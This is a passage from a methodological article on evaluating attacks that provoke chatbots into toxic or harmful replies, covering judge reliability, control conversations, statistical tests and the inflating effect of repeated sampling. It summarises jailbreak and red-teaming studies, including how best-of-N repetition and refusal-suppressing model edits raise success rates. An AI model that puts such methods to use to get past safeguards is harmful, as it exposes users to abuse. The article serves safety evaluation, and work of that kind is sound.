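| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

Someone using the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama-2 was the weaker model, while someone using OpenAI's endpoint could conclude the opposite. The human labels show little difference between the two models. Only the OpenAI result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

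The two judges went wrong for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's endpoint, which received only the replies, flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human labels did not count. A search for refusal phrases identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, so the endpoint had flagged Llama-3 for naming what it was refusing to help with.

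A judge can also match the human success rate while misjudging many individual replies. GPT-4o, given a scale but no criteria, missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms. Its total of 48 therefore matched the human total, although a third of the replies it counted were wrong. Such errors would not change the overall rate, but they would distort any analysis of which conversations were both toxic and coherent.

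These results measure harmful compliance (whether a model supplies what a user asks for in a harmful request), not toxicity. The researchers tried a toxicity classifier but excluded it because it flagged only 3 of the 1,040 replies, none of them among the 48 successes. The success rates and the ranking of the judges therefore don't apply to provoked toxicity, and even for harmful compliance the standard is one person's opinion.

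The same causes of disagreement apply to toxicity judges, which use different definitions and in some cases receive the reply without its context. When successes are rare, a few dozen false alarms can outnumber them. Disagreement may also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the replies and unanimously accepted 10. The 112 replies on which they split included 39 of the 48 successes.

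Large differences in success rate are safer to rely on. The researchers also tested an attack that alters the model itself to suppress refusals, and all eight judges rated it more successful, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. A mediocre judge can tell a 5% success rate from a 90% one, but not 4% from 5%.

### When the judge helped to produce the result

Even a fairly accurate classifier becomes unreliable when it judges replies that it also helped select. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and an attacker program tries 50 messages in each conversation and keeps the one whose reply the classifier scores as most toxic. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Using the same classifier to measure the results would then give an attack success rate of about 64% against a chatbot that never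 gave a toxic reply. A second classifier with the same error rate but unrelated errors would flag only about 2% of the selected replies.

A defence can benefit from the same circularity. If a chatbot gives 20 toxic replies in 100 attacked conversations and its operator adds a filter that catches 12 of them, users still receive the other 8. But a tester who grades the remaining replies with the filter's own classifier and threshold will count zero toxic replies, because the classifier has already passed them all.

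It is sometimes hard to notice that the same classifier has been used both to filter a chatbot and to grade it. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues describes OpenAI's moderation endpoint as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT, so it would be a poor choice for grading ChatGPT. Some developers used Perspective API to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. If Perspective API wrongly flags a dialect, developers remove much of that dialect from the training data, and the model may then score well partly because it rarely uses the dialect.

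One remedy is a held-out classifier, which isn't used to choose the attack, filter the replies or train the target chatbot. Its errors should also come from different sources than those of the classifier it checks. Detoxify is a weak check on Perspective API because it was trained on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective API. This slightly weakens the 2022 check with unused classifiers, since Toxic-bert is a Detoxify model. A classifier from another company, trained on other people's labels, would be better.

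Two independent classifiers can still miss the same kind of toxic reply, such as one that agrees with a hateful statement, so the tester also needs human labels. People should read a random sample of the replies that the classifier passed, as well as some that it flagged. In Wan and colleagues' data, checking only the replies that OpenAI's endpoint flagged would have revealed its 45 false alarms but none of the 35 successful attacks it missed.

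## How can one tell that the attack caused the toxic reply?

A toxic reply may have little to do with the attack. Some chatbots insult people unprovoked, and others turn abusive whenever a certain subject comes up, however politely the user raises it. To measure the attack's effect, the tester needs to know how often the chatbot would give toxic replies without it. The 2022 study of inconspicuous attacks did not report this figure.

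### The control conversation

The tester saves the conversation history up to the turn before the attack and continues it twice. One copy gets the attack message. The other, the control conversation, gets an ordinary message in its place. The same judge scores both replies without knowing which is which, and the tester subtracts one rate from the other:

excess toxic-reply rate = toxic-reply rate with the attack − toxic-reply rate in the control conversations

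If 20% of replies are toxic with the attack and 19% without it, the attack has almost no effect, and the chatbot's bigger problem is how often it is toxic without being attacked.

It is easier to tell whether an attack's tone caused the toxic reply when the control message is on the same subject. In the sourdough conversation, the attack is a bitter remark about the neighbours' bread. If the control message thanks the chatbot for its advice about the shelf, it differs from the attack in both subject and tone, and either could explain a difference between the replies. If the control message is a friendly remark about the neighbours' bread, the attack's bitterness is the more likely cause.

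Everything else should be the same in both versions. The history has to be an exact copy, including the chatbot's replies. If the tester reruns the conversation instead, the chatbot may answer differently on the second turn, and by the fifth the two histories are no longer comparable. The turn number should match because Xu and colleagues found that unsafe replies become more likely as a hostile conversation goes on. The temperature and other sampling settings should match because they affect how often a chatbot produces an unusual reply. If the chatbot keeps a memory of past conversations, the tester should reset it, or the attack may influence the control.

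Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one reply to the conversation with the attack and one to the version without it are weak evidence of how likely each is to produce a toxic reply. If the chance of a toxic reply after an attack message is 10%, a single try will miss it nine times out of ten. Sampling several replies gives a better estimate, provided that both versions get the same number.

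Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, doesn't remove this problem. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that two runs with the same seed can still fail to share their random choices, for instance when their inputs differ in length. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that making runs share these choices reduced the number of samples needed to compare models by up to 75%. The reduction may be smaller when comparing two messages, and the method requires control over how the model picks each word, which testers of commercial chatbots rarely have. For most testers, taking more samples is simpler.

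### A worked example

Suppose that a tester continues 200 histories both ways and takes one reply from each version.

| | Control reply toxic | Control reply not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the attack toxic | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Reply to the attack not toxic | 4 | 160 | 164 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The toxic-reply rate is 18% (36 ÷ 200) with the attack and 5% (10 ÷ 200) without it. The difference is 13 percentage points, or 26 more toxic replies than one would expect from the control conversations.

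The tester can't tell which 26 histories turned toxic because of the attack. Thirty turned toxic only with the attack, but four others turned toxic only without it, because a chatbot's replies vary from one try to the next. Some of the 30 probably turned toxic by chance too.

Could luck explain the whole difference? The usual way to check is the McNemar test, which is designed for pairs of yes-or-no results. It ignores the 166 histories in which both replies got the same verdict, since they don't favour either version. If the attack made no difference, each of the other 34 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

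z = (30 − 4) ÷ √(30 + 4) ≈ 4.46

Luck alone would produce a z beyond about 2 in either direction less than 5% of the time. With so few pairs, the exact probability is easy to compute. The chance that 34 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 4 is about 6 in a million, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The exact test is too cautious when few pairs differ, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) show in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a transplant, a lung problem appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, above the conventional limit of 0.05. A variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues checked 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, and the mid-p test never gave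 false alarms more than 5% of the time, so they recommend it over the exact test. A tester should choose the version before seeing the results, because a small evaluation can easily be significant under one and not the other.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent and that each has one verdict per version. Twenty histories with ten samples each do not give 200 independent pairs, because ten of the pairs could come from one history that is unusually likely to draw toxic replies. The tester should compute a toxic-reply rate for each history in each version and compare those rates, for example with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size and direction of the differences. None of these tests measures how large the effect is, so the tester should also report the excess rate with a confidence interval.

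### What Si and colleagues measured

The main early measurement of how often harmless messages draw toxic replies has no control conversations, but it includes several comparisons. In 2022 Si and colleagues sampled a million comments from 4chan's politics board and a million from Reddit, and sent them to two chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a larger model trained on Twitter conversations. Each comment was 5 to 20 words long and came with no conversation history. The chatbots generated their replies by beam search, which involves no random choice, so one reply per comment was enough.

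The table sorts the pairs of 4chan comments and replies by Perspective API's verdicts, with the rates in the last column calculated from the published shares:

| Chatbot | Comment | Toxic reply, share of all pairs | Non-toxic reply, share of all pairs | Rate of toxic replies to such comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small BlenderBot | Non-toxic | 5.21% | 66.64% | 7.3% |
| Small BlenderBot | Toxic | 3.17% | 24.98% | 11.3% |
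| Twitter model | Non-toxic | 2.68% | 69.15% | 3.7% |
| Twitter model | Toxic | 4.30% | 23.87% | 15.3% |

The small BlenderBot was about one and a half times as likely to give a toxic reply to an abusive comment as to a harmless one. It gave a greater number of toxic replies to harmless comments only because far more of the comments were harmless.

An operator who plans to block abusive messages needs the share of all pairs, because 5.21% is roughly what would still get through. The rate in the last column shows which comments provoke the chatbot more.

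The reversal also appears in only one of the study's ten combinations of chatbot and source, counting four Reddit communities separately. In the other nine, toxic comments produced more toxic replies in total than non-toxic comments did, and at four to eight times the rate. The 5.21% is therefore weak support for a general claim that politeness is more dangerous than abuse.

A similar problem affects the researchers' account of which harmless comments are risky. Among the non-toxic 4chan comments that drew toxic replies from the small BlenderBot, many of the most common words concerned race, gender and politics, and many of the comments were questions. But such words and questions are common on a politics board. To show that they raise the risk, the researchers would also need to report how often they occur in comments that drew non-toxic replies.

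Si and colleagues also grouped these comments by meaning and found that groups with lower toxicity scores tended to have replies with higher scores. They suggest that chatbots could respond more toxically to milder messages. However, the researchers had selected only pairs with toxic replies, so the pattern concerns how severe those replies are and can't show that mild comments draw toxic replies more often.

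For three other chatbots, the researchers compared their attack messages with three existing sets: ordinary friendly conversation, messages that people had written to be offensive, and messages from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The table gives the share of all message-reply pairs in which a non-toxic message drew a toxic reply.

| Messages | BlenderBot, medium | BlenderBot, large | DialoGPT |
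|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly conversation | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| Written to be offensive | 0.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| People trying to provoke | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| Researchers' attack | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |

The friendly messages are the closest thing to a control. Replies to the attack messages scored about 2.6, 6.0 and 8.3 points higher for toxicity than replies to the friendly ones on the three chatbots, so the attack clearly had an effect. How much of the difference is due to the subject is unknown, because the attack messages imitated comments from a politics board and the friendly ones were small talk. The baseline may also make BlenderBot look better than it otherwise would, because the small version was trained on conversations from the same collection as the friendly messages, and the larger versions may have been too.

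A toxic message can't count towards this measure, whatever the reply is, and most of the offensive messages were probably toxic (their average score was 0.67). The row for offensive messages can therefore make insulting these chatbots look about as safe as chatting with them. But the replies had higher average toxicity scores after offensive messages than after friendly ones on all three chatbots, for example 0.17 against 0.08 on DialoGPT.

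To check Perspective API, three of the researchers labelled 950 messages and replies from five chatbots. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.63, and their labels matched the classifier's 92.9% of the time. That agreement is good for most purposes, but the share of texts on which the classifier and the researchers differed, about 7%, is larger than the share of pairs in which a harmless comment got a toxic reply, which was at most 5.21% for 4chan and Reddit. If many of the differences came from the classifier marking harmless replies as toxic, those errors could account for much of the 0.5% to 1.5% found with Reddit comments. The published check combines messages with replies, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

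### Other explanations for a toxic reply

Comparing the attack with a single control message can show that the attack raised the rate of toxic replies, but not why. Four explanations are common enough to test with separate comparisons.

The chatbot may be echoing the user. If it only repeats an insult from the attack message, a classifier will probably still flag the reply. The tester can check how many toxic replies consist mainly of copied words. The tester can also add a control message that uses the same words innocently, such as a question about why people find them offensive.

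Imitation can also go beyond single words. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had language models write replies as particular social media users. The models produced few toxic replies when their instructions included none of the user's past posts, and more when they included some. The toxicity of replies from Gemini, Google's model, clustered near that of the most toxic posts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the posts' toxicity, because one version has examples to imitate and the other has none. A closer control would supply civil posts by the same user.

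The subject of a message may cause the toxic reply, whether or not the message is hostile. A chatbot that demeans a religious group after a hostile question may also do so after a calm one. To test for this, the control message should ask politely about the same group. If both replies are toxic, the developer should worry more about how the chatbot handles the subject than about the attack.

A hostile conversation history can provoke a toxic reply, just as a hostile message can. To separate the two effects, an evaluation needs to test four versions of the conversation, combining a calm or hostile history with an attack message or an ordinary one. If the chatbot is toxic after the hostile history whichever message comes next, the attack message added little.

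Comparing chatbots on real conversations can be misleading because different chatbots attract different users. A model with hostile users will probably produce more toxic replies than one with friendly users, even if the two are equally easy to provoke. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and He analysed 777,000 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare chatbots. The share of opening messages that a classifier flagged as harassment ranged from 0.2% to 7.0% across 24 models, compared with 0.3% to 2.3% for later messages. The model's behaviour in the conversation can't have provoked the opening messages, because the users had not yet received a reply. Evaluations can avoid this problem by giving every chatbot the same conversation histories.

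The order of events in real conversations is also weak evidence of cause. Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to be hostile right after the chatbot apologised, yet the models that apologised most received less hostility overall. An apology may often be a sign that the conversation had already gone wrong.

Finally, the reply may be incoherent. Si and colleagues suspect that some of their toxic replies were nearly random text, produced because the chatbot had encountered an unfamiliar word. A random slur is still unpleasant to read, but it needs a different fix from a coherent insult. Human raters can mark whether each toxic reply makes sense as an answer. If the attack message is odd, the tester can add a control message that is equally odd but harmless.

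Reading the conversations can help to sort these cases. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 conversations from the same 2023 collection in which a classifier had flagged at least one message. They traced how the most toxic message in each came about. Usually the user had written it or asked for it. The researchers distinguish replies the user demanded, where any harmless answer would have ignored the request, from replies the user provoked or hinted at, where a harmless answer was available. Unprompted toxic replies were very rare. The classifier was wrong in 4.6% of conversations, and in another 3.4% the message was toxic only in some contexts.

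A control is hardly needed when the attack explicitly asks for a toxic reply, because the instruction explains the reply. If the attack only hints at one, a reader's opinion about the cause is a guess, and nobody continued these conversations without the hint to see whether the reply would still be toxic.

### How recent chatbots respond to hostile users

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how chatbots respond to hostile users. None of those described here reports an excess toxic-reply rate for a chatbot in current use.

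The most naturalistic evidence comes from *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), in which chatbots talked with real people who had posted toxic comments online. In 21% of the conversations, participants were hostile or tried to derail the exchange, for instance by cursing at the chatbot. The chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection. This is reassuring, but the study reports no rate of toxic replies and has no control. Hostility can also depend on the chatbot. Participants were hostile in 29% of conversations under the first set of approaches and in 11% under a later set. A tester who lets each conversation run freely may therefore get different amounts of provocation in each condition.

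In larger collections of real conversations, the choice of classifier also affects whether the user or the chatbot looks hostile. In *ShareChat*, Detoxify gave higher toxicity rates than OpenAI's moderation endpoint for user messages on four of five platforms, but lower rates for chatbot replies on four of five.

The most recent experiment, reported in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested eight assistants in July 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code, and the user's messages then escalated over five turns from frustration to sustained abuse. The researchers recorded whether the assistant kept working, objected to the tone or withdrew. They did not measure toxicity, so an assistant that insulted the user while fixing the code would not stand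 out in their results.

By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over, with no offer to resume, in 24 of 48 conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15, and four assistants, including Claude Fable 5, never did. Every assistant faced the same 16 scripts three times each, so Guey and colleagues could match the conversations and compare two assistants with the McNemar test. In 15 matched pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol ended the conversation and Claude Fable 5 did not, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.00006). They call this test exploratory because they chose it after seeing the results. Both assistants also received the abuse, so comparing them does not show what the abuse caused.

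The closest thing to a test of whether the attack caused the reply is a smaller set of conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting. On the scripts that both sets shared, assistants ended 11 of 96 abusive conversations (11.5%) and 1 of 64 frustrated ones (1.6%). The researchers say that this is not a causal control, because the messages also differed in wording and repetitiveness. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier abuse. None of the endings came in the first three turns, and almost all came on the fifth, when the message was harshest and followed the most abuse.

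A sound control can also isolate the effect of something other than the attack. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) compares assistants with and without instructions to use a conciliatory style, in conflicts with users of low, medium and high resistance. The instructions substantially reduced escalation with the most resistant users. This comparison isolates the effect of the instructions, but measuring the effect of the users' hostility would require comparison with a calm user.

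The study that attracted the most attention has the least suitable comparison. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) gave ChatGPT transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces, turn by turn. Its replies became ruder by about one point every 15 turns, on a scale where a one-word insult scores about 3, and eventually included insults and threats. A news report by Desmarais (2026), *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, quotes Tantucci as saying that AI can escalate when humans do, "effectively overruling the very moral safeguards designed to prevent this".

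That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers asked ChatGPT at each turn for the "most plausible response" by one participant to another. A furious driver's most plausible response may well be an insult, so the chatbot could have been accurately predicting what an angry person would say, without any tendency to insult its own users. The researchers compared its replies with what the people in the arguments actually said, and found the people ruder. The rise in rudeness would have been much easier to interpret if they had also included calm disputes for comparison, or had someone abuse the chatbot directly, but they did neither. According to OpenAI's comment in the same report, the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

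In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment. They simulated online discussions in which several language models replied in turn to a post. They instructed the first participant to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other. The post, the order of turns and the random choices were the same in both, and the later participants always had neutral instructions. The researchers excluded the first participant's messages when they measured toxicity, so its hostility could not directly inflate the result.

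Across 200 pairs of discussions, the later messages had an average Detoxify score 0.168 higher in the hostile version (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.226). This is a difference in average scores, not in the rate of toxic replies, and the effect was uneven. About one in twenty later messages in the hostile version scored 0.93 or more, while many others must have stayed civil.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the history the later participants received. The difference was 0.268 when they had the whole transcript, 0.166 when they had only the message they were answering, and 0.012 when they had only a summary. The summaries had little effect on the average, but they would be hard to filter out because every one scored below the usual threshold of 0.5.

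The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and its participants played forum users rather than assistants. The size of the effect may be quite different for a current chatbot talking to one angry person, but the same design would work with few changes. The tester would replace the hostile participant with an attack message and the constructive one with an ordinary message on the same subject, then count the toxic replies to each.

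## How should toxic replies be counted, and how certain is the rate?

Two testers can score the same conversations with the same judge and still publish very different success rates, because they count different things. Chance and the judge's mistakes also affect the rate, and a tester can estimate by how much.

### Four rates from the same conversations

Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations, five on each of 20 topics, and the chatbot replies ten times in each conversation. The judge finds 30 toxic replies in 18 conversations, which cover 11 of the topics. Four of the toxic replies are the last reply in a conversation.

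| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Conversations with a toxic final reply | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Conversations with any toxic reply | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Topics on which any of five conversations had a toxic reply | 11 of 20 | 55% |

All four rates are correct, but they measure different things. The share of replies measures how much of the chatbot's output is toxic, while the share of conversations is closer to how many users would meet abuse. Counting only final replies works well if the attack message always comes last, but it misses an insult that the chatbot apologises for one turn later. The share of topics measures how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed, so it means little without the number of attempts.

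Longer conversations and extra attempts raise the last two rates even if the chatbot stays the same. If each reply has a chance p of being toxic, and the replies are independent, then over K replies:

chance of at least one toxic reply = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each reply has a 2% chance of being toxic, about 18% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one toxic reply. The same calculation applies to K separate attempts on one topic.

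Independence is a strong assumption. An average of 2% could also come from a chatbot that has a 20% chance of a toxic reply at every turn in one conversation out of ten, and no chance in the other nine. Only 9% of its conversations would then contain a toxic reply. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the unknown chance of success with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, instead of assuming a single fixed p. A reader who has only the average can't fit such a curve, and so can't reliably convert one kind of rate into another.

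A tester who has sampled many replies to the same message can estimate the chance for a smaller number of attempts directly. If c of n replies are toxic, the estimate for k attempts is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this estimator for both problem solving and jailbreaking. With 2 toxic replies in 20, the estimated chance of at least one toxic reply in five attempts is 45%. The simpler formula, applied to the observed 10% rate, gives 41%, and its estimates are too low on average.

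### Rates that cannot be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if both estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They find that jailbreaking papers often make flawed comparisons, much like judging which of two medical treatments is better by comparing one's two-year survival rate with the other's three-year rate. The term "attack success rate" is also confusing because these papers usually report the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeed, and a goal may get one attempt or several hundred.

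One published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but these figures can't show which method is more effective because they are based on different numbers of replies. The 89% came from sampling 392 replies to each request and judging the most promising one, while the 31% came from a single reply per request. A request that works only 1% of the time would work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

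Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could raise attack success by sending 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models from 2023. They sampled 49 replies to each request under each of 49 generation settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

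The two rates behaved differently because more randomness spread the successes over more requests. Some requests that had often worked now worked less often, while others went from almost no chance of working to a small one, so the average barely changed. But small chances add up over many attempts, so a request with a 3% chance of working per reply has a 78% chance of working at least once in 49 replies.

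They then took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times without altering it. At a temperature of 2.0, Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one reply that the judge counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for a single unaltered attempt and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, which had about 50 attempts per request. The two studies' judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the other methods scored below 60% on this model, so a method that gets 50 attempts has to beat 50 unaltered repetitions to show that its technique adds anything beyond the extra attempts.

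Repetition also matters at ordinary temperatures, which are far below 2.0. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. None succeeded in the study's single-reply baseline. With 100 replies per request, half succeeded at least once according to a prompted judge, and all did according to a search for refusal phrases. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 0.7% per reply would produce the 50%. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so even 50% may be too high.

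A different weakness of the 83% is that many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A test of provoked toxicity avoids this problem, because an insult is toxic even if the message before it was innocent.

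Giving each method a different number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack allowed up to 25 replies per request led an attack allowed only one by 32 percentage points. When both were allowed up to five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the first attack organised its search, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

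The same mismatch can arise between an attack and its control. Suppose an attack has no effect and 1% of replies are toxic either way. If the tester tries the attack 50 times on each history and the control message once, the share of histories with at least one toxic reply will be about 40% for the attack and 1% for the control, because of the unequal number of attempts. It is best to fix the number of turns and attempts in advance and publish the verdict on every reply, so that readers can compute whichever rate they need.

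A tester who only wants to know whether a chatbot can be provoked needs one confirmed toxic reply, not a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism.

### How much of the rate is luck?

The success rate of about 20% in the 2022 study of inconspicuous attacks came from 100 conversations per attack. Another 100 conversations with the same chatbot might easily have given 15% or 25%. Researchers can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

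The textbook interval uses a normal approximation, which works poorly in small tests and for rates near zero. If none of 100 replies is toxic, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the chatbot is never toxic. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with true rates between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It does worse when toxic replies are rare. At a true rate of 2%, about 13% of samples of 100 contain no toxic replies, and the interval misses the true rate in all of those.

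The Wilson interval is more reliable:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 20 toxic replies in 100 conversations, the Wilson interval runs from about 13% to 29%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a simple Bayesian one, and find the so-called exact interval wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results from 15 to 100 items.

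A chatbot that gives no toxic replies in 100 conversations could still have a true rate of about 3%, since a chatbot with that rate would pass such a test 5% of the time. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 3.7%. For a chatbot with millions of users, a 3% rate would be a serious problem. To lower the limit from about 3% to 0.3%, the tester would need 1,000 conversations without a toxic reply.

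Comparing two attacks takes more data than measuring one. The usual approximation for the number of conversations per attack is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 15% rate takes about 900 conversations per attack. With only 100 per attack, the test would detect that difference about 15% of the time. Distinguishing 20% from 10% takes about 200 per attack, but distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, even though the rate is halved in both cases.

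These numbers assume separate sets of conversations. If both attacks continue the same histories, the paired test described earlier can often manage with fewer.

### Replies from the same conversation are not independent

A thousand replies from 100 conversations are weaker evidence than a thousand replies from a thousand conversations. Once a chatbot has turned abusive, it may well stay abusive for several turns, and a friendly exchange is likely to stay friendly. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the rate:

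design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of replies per conversation, and ρ is the intraclass correlation between verdicts in the same conversation. With ten replies per conversation and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 1,000 replies give only as much information as about 357 independent ones. If 20% of the replies are toxic, the margin of error grows from 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points.

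A conversation of any length gives no more information about the rate than 1/ρ independent replies, which is five in this case. A tester with a fixed budget therefore gets a more precise rate from many short conversations than from a few long ones. But if the chatbot only becomes toxic after 20 turns, the rate from short conversations would be precise but would miss that toxicity.

The simplest solution is to count one result per conversation, such as whether it contains any toxic reply. A tester who wants the share of replies that are toxic can use a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations. For a test of 100 conversations with ten replies each, a program draws 100 conversations at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten replies from each. It computes the toxic-reply rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler (2026),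 in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies the same principle to comparisons of models by resampling test items and keeping both models' answers to each item together. To compare an attack with its control, a tester would resample the conversation histories they share.

The bootstrap is unsuitable for small tests. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items and advises against using them for tests that small. The bootstrap also fails when a test has no toxic replies, because every resample will have a rate of zero. Bowyer and colleagues tried a standard formula that corrects for clustering, but its intervals also missed the true rate too often in small samples. They favour a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate.

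Conversations can also form clusters when they share an attack message. If a tester sends each of 20 attack messages in 50 conversations, the 1,000 results measure the toxicity rate for those messages more precisely than the rate for similar ones. To draw conclusions about that kind of message in general, the tester should resample the messages, keeping all of each message's conversations together.

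### What the judge's mistakes do to the rate

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of a judge that makes systematic errors. Two numbers describe those errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic replies that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If the true toxic-reply rate is α, then:

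expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose 2% of replies are toxic, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. In 1,000 replies, it flags 18 of the 20 toxic ones and about 29 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the flagged replies are harmless.

Now suppose that an attack uses strange messages and the chatbot answers them strangely but politely. If the judge's FPR doubles to 6% on these replies, the measured rate rises to 7.7% even though the chatbot is no more toxic. A control conversation doesn't fix this, because false alarms cancel out of the excess toxic-reply rate only if the judge makes them equally often in both versions. Here the control would have a measured rate of 4.7%, so the attack would seem to add 3 percentage points.

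False alarms add up over a conversation, just as they do over an attacker's repeated tries. If the false positive rate is 3% per reply and errors are independent, 26% of ten-reply conversations with a harmless chatbot would contain at least one false alarm.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, so the first system appears clearly less safe even though the two are equally safe. Their formula implies that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

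The example is invented, but other researchers have noticed similar differences in practice. The developers of one attack reported that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of giving safe answers, which their judges often mistook for harmful ones. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target system and each attack.

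*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much judges can vary. Its researchers ran five attacks on four models and used one judge to flag apparently harmful replies. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and, by the paper's counts, found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) On a balanced subset, other judges were right little more than half the time, and their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For example, when the "attack" was an unaltered request, one judge correctly labelled 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

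Judges in general do better than the comparison with a coin flip suggests. One judge had already counted every labelled reply as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the set leaves out the easy refusals that make up most of the replies in such tests. The comparison does show that judges are weak on the replies that decide the success rate. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it had many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison it had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

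### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

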